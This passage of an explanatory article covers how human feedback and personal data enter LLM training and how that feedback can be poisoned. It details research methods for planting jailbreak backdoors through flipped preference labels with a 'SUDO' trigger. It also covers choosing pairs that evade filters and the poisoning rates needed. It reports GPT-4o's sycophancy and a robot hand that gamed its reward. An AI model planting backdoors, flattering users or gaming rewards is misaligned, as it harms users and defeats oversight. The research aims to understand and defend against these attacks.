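# Security of Human Feedback and Personal Data in AI Training

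## How human judgements and private data enter a model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, which makes it good at continuing a document but not especially good at answering a question. In post-training, developers change its behaviour using a smaller, more deliberate collection of human-written answers, comparisons between answers, and ratings from users. The human feedback pipeline is the chain of people, companies and software that collects these judgements and trains a model on them. It includes annotators, who are paid to write, compare or rate model outputs. Many work through feedback suppliers, companies that recruit annotators and sell their work to AI developers.

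Much of this material is in proprietary datasets, which a company controls and does not publish, and it often contains personal data, roughly any information about an identifiable person. Somebody could corrupt the judgements and so change the model. The personal data could also reach people who should not have it, through a human reviewer, a break-in at a supplier or the trained model itself. An attack can involve both risks when a person adds training data in order to extract what other people contributed.

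### From the user's screen to the annotator's

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to soften a letter about late rent. The conversation contains the tenant's name, the landlord's name, an address and the sum owed, even though the landlord took no part in it.

When a user votes on an answer, the vote adds a label to a dataset and also gives new readers access to the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and by default it does not train on those of business customers. But if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the entire conversation may be used for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company does not train on data from its commercial products by default, but that when a user votes, it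 stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying guidance, a user who has switched off activity saving and then sends feedback also sends the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and content from connected apps.

Next, a person may read the chat. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers. They judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before a service provider receives it. This does not by itself remove names the tenant typed, and Google asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Developers also filter the data. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* describes automated tools that remove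 or obscure sensitive data, while OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states that some of the company's training data may still include personal information.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, describes the annotator's side of this process. A contractor who goes by the name Katya took two jobs through Mercor, a feedback supplier. On the first, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". On the second job, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She scored how well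 the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. An annotator doing this work can read a stranger's conversation and also decide how it will count in training.

By now the record may exist in several places. OpenAI stores content on its own systems and on those of service providers around the world, and may send selected portions to providers for annotation. It requires these providers to keep the content confidential and logs all access to user content. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity they came from. The security of a supplier's copy depends on that supplier's staff and defences, and one supplier, Mercor, has already suffered a breach.

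### From the record to the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from its GPT-3 model with the help of 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, who saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could train on their data. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user and filtered the training prompts for personally identifiable information. The cap also limits how much a single account can add to the dataset.

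Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. In the tenant's case, the annotator would write a better letter, and training would raise the probability of each word in it, including the names and the sum owed if nobody had removed them.

Good answers take a long time to write, and people often find it easier to judge which of two is better. Hence the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that the annotator preferred. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, and any ranking breaks down into pairs. From the pairs a developer trains a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as a human would. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

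P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because it depends only on the difference.

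The developer then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for each label. With scores of 2 and 1, a label in favour of A gives a loss of 0.31. If the annotator reverses the label, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the two scores about 2.7 times as strongly, in the wrong direction. One reversed label on a pair that the reward model already orders correctly therefore has a stronger effect than one honest label, although the honest labels in an ordinary dataset far outnumber it.

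Reinforcement learning comes last. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With a reward model built on human comparisons, the method is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(model, reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the reference, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without the penalty, a model can start producing odd text that the reward model overrates. InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000 prompts, all from customers and none with a human label. The reward model extends the annotators' judgements to conversations that no annotator has rated,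 and an error in it can spread well beyond the pairs that caused it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They took the same objective and solved it for the reward. An answer's reward then equals β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become since the start of training, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and a developer can train the chatbot on preference pairs directly. The loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO, is:

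loss = −E[ log σ( β · log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β · log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)) ) ]

In this formula, x is the prompt, A the preferred answer and B the rejected one. π(A|x) is the probability of A under the model in training, and π_ref(A|x) is its probability under the frozen reference. The first logarithm measures how much more likely A has become, and the second does the same for B. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. σ is the sigmoid again, which converts the gap between the two answers into the probability that A is preferred. E averages over all pairs, and the minus sign turns a high probability into a low loss.

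Before training starts, both ratios equal 1, so the gap is 0, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with β at 0.5 the gap becomes 0.69, σ gives 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. As in the reward model, the pairs that the chatbot orders wrongly have the largest effect on training.

Up and down votes are a third kind of label, besides written answers and preference pairs. A vote attaches a single bit to a single answer, and without a second answer for comparison, it mixes the quality of the answer with the difficulty of the question and the mood of the user. Developers can still turn votes into a reward, as OpenAI did in an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's early assessment,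 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, and that the votes had probably amplified the shift in behaviour, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI described no attack, and badly weighted votes from ordinary users seem to have been part of the cause.

### Integrity and confidentiality

In security, integrity means that nobody corrupts the data, and confidentiality means that nobody reads it without permission. Some datasets need mainly one of these. A public benchmark has no secrets but has to be accurate. A feedback dataset needs both, because people outside the company write much of it, because it alters how a product behaves, and because it holds conversations that users thought of as private. In a typical pipeline, access runs roughly as follows:

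| Stage | Who can change the record | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The user and the model | The user and the developer's authorised staff |
| Annotation | The annotator and anyone who corrects the annotator's work | The same people, and project managers |
| Storage at a supplier | The supplier's administrators, or an intruder with their access | The same people, and any staff with read access |
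| Supervised fine-tuning | The developer's staff, who select and filter examples | The developer's staff; later, perhaps, anyone who can query the model |
| Reward model training | The developer's staff; annotators only through labels already given | The developer's staff |
| Reinforcement learning | The developer's staff, who choose the prompts; the reward model supplies the scores | The developer's staff; later, perhaps, anyone who can query the model |

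Measures that protect privacy can weaken the integrity of feedback, and vice versa. Removing the link between a chat and an account protects the user, but makes it harder to notice that a hundred suspicious votes came from one person. A second reviewer may catch a dishonest label, but this exposes private text, such as a tenant's letter, to another person.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), divides the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which require something other than RLHF. It lists "Individual human evaluators can poison data" among the tractable ones. Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. In their example, an annotator prefers harmful behaviour whenever a chosen phrase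 appears. This plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only that phrase triggers. Casper, Davies and colleagues were unsure how feasible this was, but noted that a similar attack on supervised fine-tuning had worked with very few examples. They also warned that cost pressure would push companies towards free data from users, some of it possibly poisoned, and wanted companies to disclose how they select evaluators and guard against poisoning.

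Casper and colleagues give privacy much less attention. Their introduction mentions that deployed RLHF models had revealed sensitive private information, but their list of problems omits it, and they do not discuss who reads users' conversations during annotation. They called a problem "tractable" if they judged that developers could fix it, and did not test whether developers had.

### What feeds post-training in 2026

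Developers have since added rewards that need no person to judge each answer. *RubricHub* (2026) describes a progression from human preferences to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and then to rubrics. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, for instance by running the model's code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. For tasks with no such check, researchers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model acting as a judge assesses an answer against each criterion, and the results are combined into one score. Training therefore depends strongly on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. Developers still use preference pairs, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checks are unavailable.

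Rubrics explain much of the demand for expert contractors. No objective test can show whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work consists of, 凤凰网 reports. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. It also plans an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The leading laboratories also still use human preference labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work for people on data platforms.

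Users are still a source. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data, chats from users who gave feedback or permission, private datasets from third parties, synthetic data from other models, and data from employees' use of internal models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users, human trainers and researchers as sources, and reports growing use of synthetic data. Neither document gives proportions, so an outsider cannot tell how much a user's thumbs-up counts relative to an expert's rubric.

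The newer sources of feedback change where a person can interfere. With an AI judge, people may not have to read the tenant's letter, and a program that runs code against tests does not need an annotator for each answer. But people still write many of the rubrics and tests, and a single criterion affects every answer the judge scores with it, whereas a preference label covers only one pair of answers.

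## What counts as corrupted feedback

Suppose two annotators compare two drafts of a tenant's letter, and both mark the worse draft as better. One misread the instructions, and the other wants the chatbot to give bad advice. Only the second has poisoned the data, but nothing in the dataset distinguishes the two labels.

### Intent and effect

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) among the possible targets, since developers may collect the feedback from large numbers of people.

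Feedback counts as poisoned when it meets two conditions. It is not an honest response to what the developer asked for, and the person responsible for it intends to influence the model. Ordinary annotators also supply examples that change what the model learns, but they are not adversaries, because developers pay them to do this. An intruder who edits other people's labels at a supplier does meet both conditions.

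Deliberately bad feedback is attempted poisoning whether or not it affects the model. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either ignored the answers and chose at random, or picked the worst one on purpose to sabotage training. The random choices were careless work rather than poisoning. The contractor doubted that these ratings made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. A developer would have to train the model with and without those labels to find out.

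### Errors without an attacker

Honest people disagree most when the material is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 165 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform to classify texts from published studies, disagreed more on the texts that also divided other human coders or language models. Two careful annotators might differ on whether a tenant should apologise for paying late. A label that contradicts everyone else's on an easy pair is more suspicious, although it could still be a mistake.

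Careless errors tend to cancel out if they are independent. If each annotator mislabels 20% of pairs at random, a majority vote of three is wrong on only about 10%. Bias doesn't cancel, because people who lean in the same direction make the same mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of annotators who are told to select text that satisfies certain constraints and may come to prefer evasive or empty answers. Adding more annotators with the same instructions would repeat the error.

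A model can also exploit flaws in its reward when nobody has tampered with the feedback. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used two-dimensional images to judge how well a simulated robotic hand grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. The annotators reported what they saw, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

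Finally, an attacker can interfere when someone uses the model, without changing the training data. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a chatbot will read. NIST classes this as a deployment-time attack. It doesn't change the model, so removing the hidden instructions ends the attack, whereas a poisoned model stays corrupted until someone retrains or repairs it.

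### What attackers control and what they want

An attacker's options depend on which parts of a training record the attacker can write.

| Control | Who might have it | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | An annotator who compares answers that the developer supplies | Reversing chosen preferences | The pairs already exist |
| Prompt and label | An annotator who converses with a model and rates its answers | Raising a chosen subject or phrase, then rewarding a chosen kind of answer | The model writes the answers |
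| Whole example | An annotator who writes example answers, or an intruder at a supplier | Writing both the prompt and the answer for the model to imitate | Reviewers and filters can inspect the text |
| Votes alone | A user who rates answers | Rewarding or punishing an answer with a single bit | The developer decides how much votes count |

These categories can overlap. A chatbot user normally writes the prompt and casts the vote, so if the developer trains on the whole conversation, that user controls both. An attacker may also control the prompt but not the label. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker plants examples that carry correct labels.

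Label-only attacks have attracted particular attention because assigning labels is a preference annotator's ordinary job. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes them from injection attacks, which add new comparisons, and from the ordinary noise caused by difficult tasks, scarce experts and systematic differences between annotators. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats the attack as an optimisation problem and analyses the lowest cost at which reversed labels can steer a reward model to a chosen target.

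Some attackers want to damage the model generally, for example by making its answers worse for everyone. Others want to change its behaviour only on one topic, such as a company or a politician. A third aim is to plant a backdoor, which paid annotators could do through their normal work. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control over later inputs as well as training data, because someone has to supply the trigger that activates the backdoor. If the trigger is a common word, however, ordinary users will supply it without knowing.

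### Pasted answers and tired workers

Some annotators submit a chatbot's work as their own. Three contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that reviewers of other people's work are not allowed to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor who had used AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work, and explained, "I just needed a little boost." Mercor, the supplier that employed two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

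These workers misrepresented their answers to finish the job and be paid, so this is fraud on the buyer rather than poisoning. The developer paid for a human judgement and received another model's, along with that model's habits and mistakes. The result isn't necessarily worse. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models agreed with human coders about as well as human coders agreed with one another, while crowd workers did consistently worse. But as Casper and colleagues point out, outsourcing to a chatbot defeats the purpose of human oversight. If annotators are there to catch errors that models share, a model's labels are a poor substitute even when they are usually right.

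Nobody outside the industry seems to know how common AI-generated responses are among feedback suppliers. The closest evidence comes from research platforms. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers may be missing cases. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones.

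Other estimates are lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis that found little sign of chatbots in online surveys, except on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they appeared to have completed 16% of responses. People are more tempted to use a chatbot when they have to write a paragraph than when they have to tick a box, so each figure may be right for the task it covers. Expert annotators earn more than crowd workers and have more to lose, but they also write longer answers, which may make using a chatbot more tempting.

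Errors caused by fatigue and time pressure are easier to classify, because a worker who has four minutes for a ten-minute task and guesses at the end is not trying to manipulate the model. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median wage was $15 an hour. Of those given an estimated time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A woman who rated answers for Google told the Guardian that tighter constraints had made her doubt the quality of her work, according to the article reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

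The union has an interest in these findings, which rest on workers' opinions about accuracy rather than measurements of it. Still, Casper and colleagues identify the same incentive, noting that companies often pay per example, which rewards people for cutting corners. The employer's schedule can therefore lower the quality of feedback even when no annotator intends it.

### Sincere votes for a political cause

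A large group of users might consistently favour answers that match its politics. If they truthfully tell the developer which answers they prefer, they have not poisoned the feedback, even if the model shifts in a direction that other people dislike. The developer has a sampling problem, because the choice of whom to ask can bias a model, just as their answers can. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, for reasons that remain unclear, and note that OpenAI had selected its annotators partly for agreement with its researchers.

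Whether feedback is corrupted depends on what the rater was asked. An annotator who is instructed to favor politically neutral answers but marks them down to influence the model is not responding honestly. Someone who votes from fifty accounts isn't either. Exaggeration is a middle case. If training averages everyone's ratings, a user who wants slightly more conservative answers can shift the average further by always endorsing the most conservative one.

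*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu et al., 2023) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that in elections with three or more possible winners, any voting rule other than a dictatorship sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Training a reward model creates a similar incentive, although the theorem doesn't apply directly because the training is not an election with one winner. A vote that misreports preferences for this reason meets both conditions for poisoning, although many people would consider it ordinary political behavior.

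### GPT-4o and the users who liked flattery

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Staff monitored early signals over the weekend and could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

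OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, on May 2, it said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change, an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, had probably amplified the flattery. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

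OpenAI did not disclose how heavily it had weighted the votes or report training the same update without them, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the sycophancy. Votes were also not entirely new to the process. The first post describes them as one of the usual signals for shaping a model's behaviour. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was "risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

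OpenAI released the update because the results of its standard tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good. Such trials count thumbs-up votes among their measures, so the same preference for agreeable answers that had distorted the training could also make the update look like a success. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

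OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to that process. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when quantitative results are good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. It had said in the first post that it would weight long-term satisfaction more heavily and train explicitly against sycophancy. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on votes.

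This episode was not poisoning under the two conditions. Users voted for answers they liked, and OpenAI gave no indication that anyone had set out to change the model. The users shared a bias and the model learned to exploit it, which fits the description of sycophancy in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* as tailoring responses to the quirks of human evaluators instead of making the responses better. People who wanted a more flattering chatbot could try to produce the same shift by coordinating their votes.

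### Whether the motive matters

A reversed label produces the same training loss whether the annotator was malicious, tired or mistaken. One could therefore argue that intent is irrelevant and that developers should simply look for bad labels. The GPT-4o episode partly supports this argument, because sincere votes helped to degrade a product that 500 million people were using each week. The cause of each bad label may matter very little to someone who has to repair a model.

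An attacker can choose which labels to corrupt. Wang and colleagues tested such an attack on LLaMA-7B, a small language model, using a public dataset of preferences about harmful answers. Their hypothetical attacker could only reverse labels, and wanted the model to write longer answers, which cost more to produce. The attacker first found the pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer, then kept those whose two answers an uncorrupted reward model scored almost equally. Reversing a label raises the reward model's loss on that pair by exactly the difference between the two scores, so reversing close pairs disturbs the model least. Of the pairs that remained, the attacker reversed those with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

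For comparison, Wang and colleagues reversed the same number of labels at random among the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. The results were:

| Training labels | Answers longer than the clean model's | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | – | 7.41% |
| 5% reversed at random | 57.09% | 13.65% |
| 5% reversed by choice | 73.10% | 9.90% |

The chosen reversals advanced the attacker's goal more than the random ones did, and caused fewer of the changes that a safety test would detect. Even the random reversals favoured longer answers, because all of them came from pairs in which the longer answer had lost, so the experiment probably understates the difference between an attack and ordinary noise. But this attacker could search the whole dataset and use a clean reward model, while one annotator at a supplier usually sees only a small part of the data.

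An attacker can also adapt to a defence. If a developer starts to discard labels that contradict a confident reward model, the filter will keep catching tired annotators' errors, but a saboteur who learns of it can switch to mislabelling close pairs. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which reversing a carefully selected 0.3% of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model and get past conventional defences.

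Annotators who use AI to do their work want their pay and have no interest in damaging the model, but they too will change their behaviour to avoid a check. An internal document that Cox obtained instructs reviewers on OpenAI projects not to tell annotators why they suspect AI use, because "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." For any source of bad feedback, a developer therefore needs to ask whether the people behind it have something to gain by getting past the filter.

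## Backdoors planted by paid annotators

Developers teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests by paying annotators to write harmful prompts, read two answers to each and mark the less harmful one. A dishonest annotator could add a secret word to the prompts and mark the more harmful answers instead. The harmful prompts would raise no suspicion, because the developer asked for them. Casper and colleagues described an attack of this kind in 2023 without knowing how feasible it was. Rando and Tramèr then tried it in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023).

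Earlier backdoors in language models had narrow aims, such as making a model write negatively about one company or person. Rando and Tramèr wanted a universal backdoor, with which a single word would make the model answer any harmful request. Their usual trigger was "SUDO", after the Unix command that gives a user an administrator's powers.

### Reversing the reward

The attacker in this threat model is an annotator in a pipeline like the one Anthropic described in 2022. The attacker can write any prompt, sees two answers from a model without safety training, and chooses between them, but cannot write the answers, change other people's labels or alter the training code. The attacker also wants the finished model to behave safely when the trigger is absent, because otherwise the developer's tests would expose the attack.

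The first target is the reward model, which should rank answers correctly on ordinary prompts and wrongly on prompts with the trigger:

r(p, harmless) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + trigger, harmless) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

Here r(p, x) is the reward model's score for answer x to prompt p. The honest and poisoned labels don't contradict each other, because the trigger is part of the prompt. A reward model can fit both by learning to reverse its ranking of answers when the trigger word appears.

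Hiring annotators for a full experiment would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr edited a dataset that Anthropic had published. Its harmlessness portion has about 42,500 preference pairs, and for each pair one annotator both wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. Rando and Tramèr picked pairs at random, added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models from two versions of LLaMA-2, an open model. The versions, 7B and 13B, have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, the share of about 2,200 test pairs in which it scored the harmless answer higher.

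| Pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would not notice the backdoor, because accuracy without the trigger barely changed. With the trigger, 212 poisoned pairs (0.5%) were enough to push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, though the 7B model preferred the harmful answer only 57.5% of the time. When 5% of the pairs were poisoned, it preferred the harmful answer about 72% of the time, roughly as often as a clean reward model prefers the harmless one.

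Six other trigger strings, one of them a single character, worked about as well. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those about murder, did not consistently help the attacker.

### Why the chatbot is harder to corrupt

A corrupted reward model harms users only if it also corrupts the chatbot trained with it. Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned 7B reward models to train chatbots of both sizes, then gave the chatbots 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored how harmful the answers were. The backdoor appeared in the chatbots when 5% of the data, or about 2,100 pairs, was poisoned, which is about ten times the amount needed to corrupt the reward model. It grew stronger at 10%.

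One reason is that the attacker's labels directly train only the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot learns the backdoor only when it happens to write something harmful after the trigger and receives a higher score for it than for a refusal. Adding poisoned pairs makes the reward model score harmful answers further above refusals when the trigger is present, and gives the chatbot more prompts on which harmful answers can be rewarded.

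The trigger also has to appear in this second stage, reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts there, as Anthropic's 2022 description suggested. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear, and the reversed scores would have no effect. OpenAI took all the prompts for InstructGPT's final stage from customers, so a contractor could not have placed a trigger there through annotation work.

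Rando and Tramèr suggested a third reason, that the method tolerates bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often. They did not test this separately.

Two changes lowered the poisoning rate needed to plant the backdoor. When the chatbot was trained on the reinforcement learning data twice, 3% was enough, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at 3%, but the trigger then had little effect on other subjects.

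When the full attack worked, RLHF spread the unsafe behaviour to subjects that the poisoned pairs had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not. Developers value RLHF because it extends safe behaviour in the same way, from a limited set of examples to new situations.

Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical in practice. How practical it is depends on the size of the workforce. InstructGPT had 40 contractors, so two of them would have produced 5% of the data if they had all done equal amounts of work. At a supplier with thousands of annotators, many would have to collude to poison the same share, though a small group might be enough if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

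### What other attackers could do

Other researchers of the same period studied attackers with different powers. Wang and colleagues, whose attack made a model's answers longer, also built a version with a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker write entire preference pairs to promote or disparage a chosen name. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to direct preference optimization (DPO).

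| Attack | Attacker's powers | Pairs poisoned | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, with trigger | Search the whole dataset and reverse labels | 5% | Answers longer than the clean model's on 70% of triggered questions and 54% of others |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add new pairs, including the answers | 1% or 4.6% | Chosen name in the chosen tone in at least 10% of replies, in 18 of 24 tests |
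| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs | Add a trigger and reverse labels | 4–5% | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | The same, plus a clean trained copy of the model for choosing pairs | 0.5% | Harmful answers, though milder than with selected pairs at 4% |

Wang and colleagues objected that annotators can often only rank answers, and that a developer could easily spot a strange word such as "SUDO". They chose a trigger that was already in the data, the word "How" at the start of a question, so their attacker never had to write anything. But the attack also affected answers to questions without the trigger. Their average length grew from 62 tokens (words or parts of words) to 71, and the share that an automatic classifier rated harmful rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. A routine safety test might catch that. Ordinary users would also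 set off this backdoor constantly, which suits an attacker who wants to raise costs but not one who wants secret access.

The attack in *Best-of-Venom* has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense. Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and used Google's PaLM 2 model to write answers that praised or criticised them. They added these answers to two public preference datasets, which they used for both supervised fine-tuning and training the reward model. The chatbot then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. They ran this cycle three times.

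Praise was easier to plant than criticism. On one dataset, all six names were mentioned favourably in at least 95% of replies. Such an attack would probably fail, since users would soon notice a chatbot that praised Coca Cola in almost every answer. In five of the attempts to plant criticism, the name appeared as intended in 3% of replies or fewer.

These experiments also support Rando and Tramèr's explanation of why the second stage is hard to poison. Reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour only if the chatbot sometimes produces it. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned chatbot already mentioned the name in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its samples, before the reward model had any influence. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned chatbot's answers, it seldom selected the planted ones until they were the majority. An attacker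 therefore does much better with access to both datasets than to only one.

### Choosing which pairs to poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr, with three open models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They first trained a clean model with DPO, then scored each pair by the gap inside the DPO loss, which is large when training has moved the model strongly towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. As with a reward model, reversing such a pair has a strong effect, so the attacker added a trigger to the highest-scoring pairs and reversed them. Wang and colleagues had instead reversed close pairs, to leave the model's other behaviour intact.

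GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, after five passes through the data, the average ratings were:

| Pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, poisoning 0.5% of the data, chosen by score, did as much damage as poisoning 4% chosen at random. It did somewhat less damage than the random 4% when measured by a clean reward model's scores. The attack also took time to work, since the rating was only 2.09 after two passes over the training data.

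An attacker using this method has to see the whole dataset and know, or correctly guess, which model the developer is training. The best pairs to poison for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from the best pairs for Mistral and Gemma. Without a trigger, an attacker who chose pairs by score still had to poison 25% of the dataset to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random.

### Whether DPO is easier to poison than RLHF

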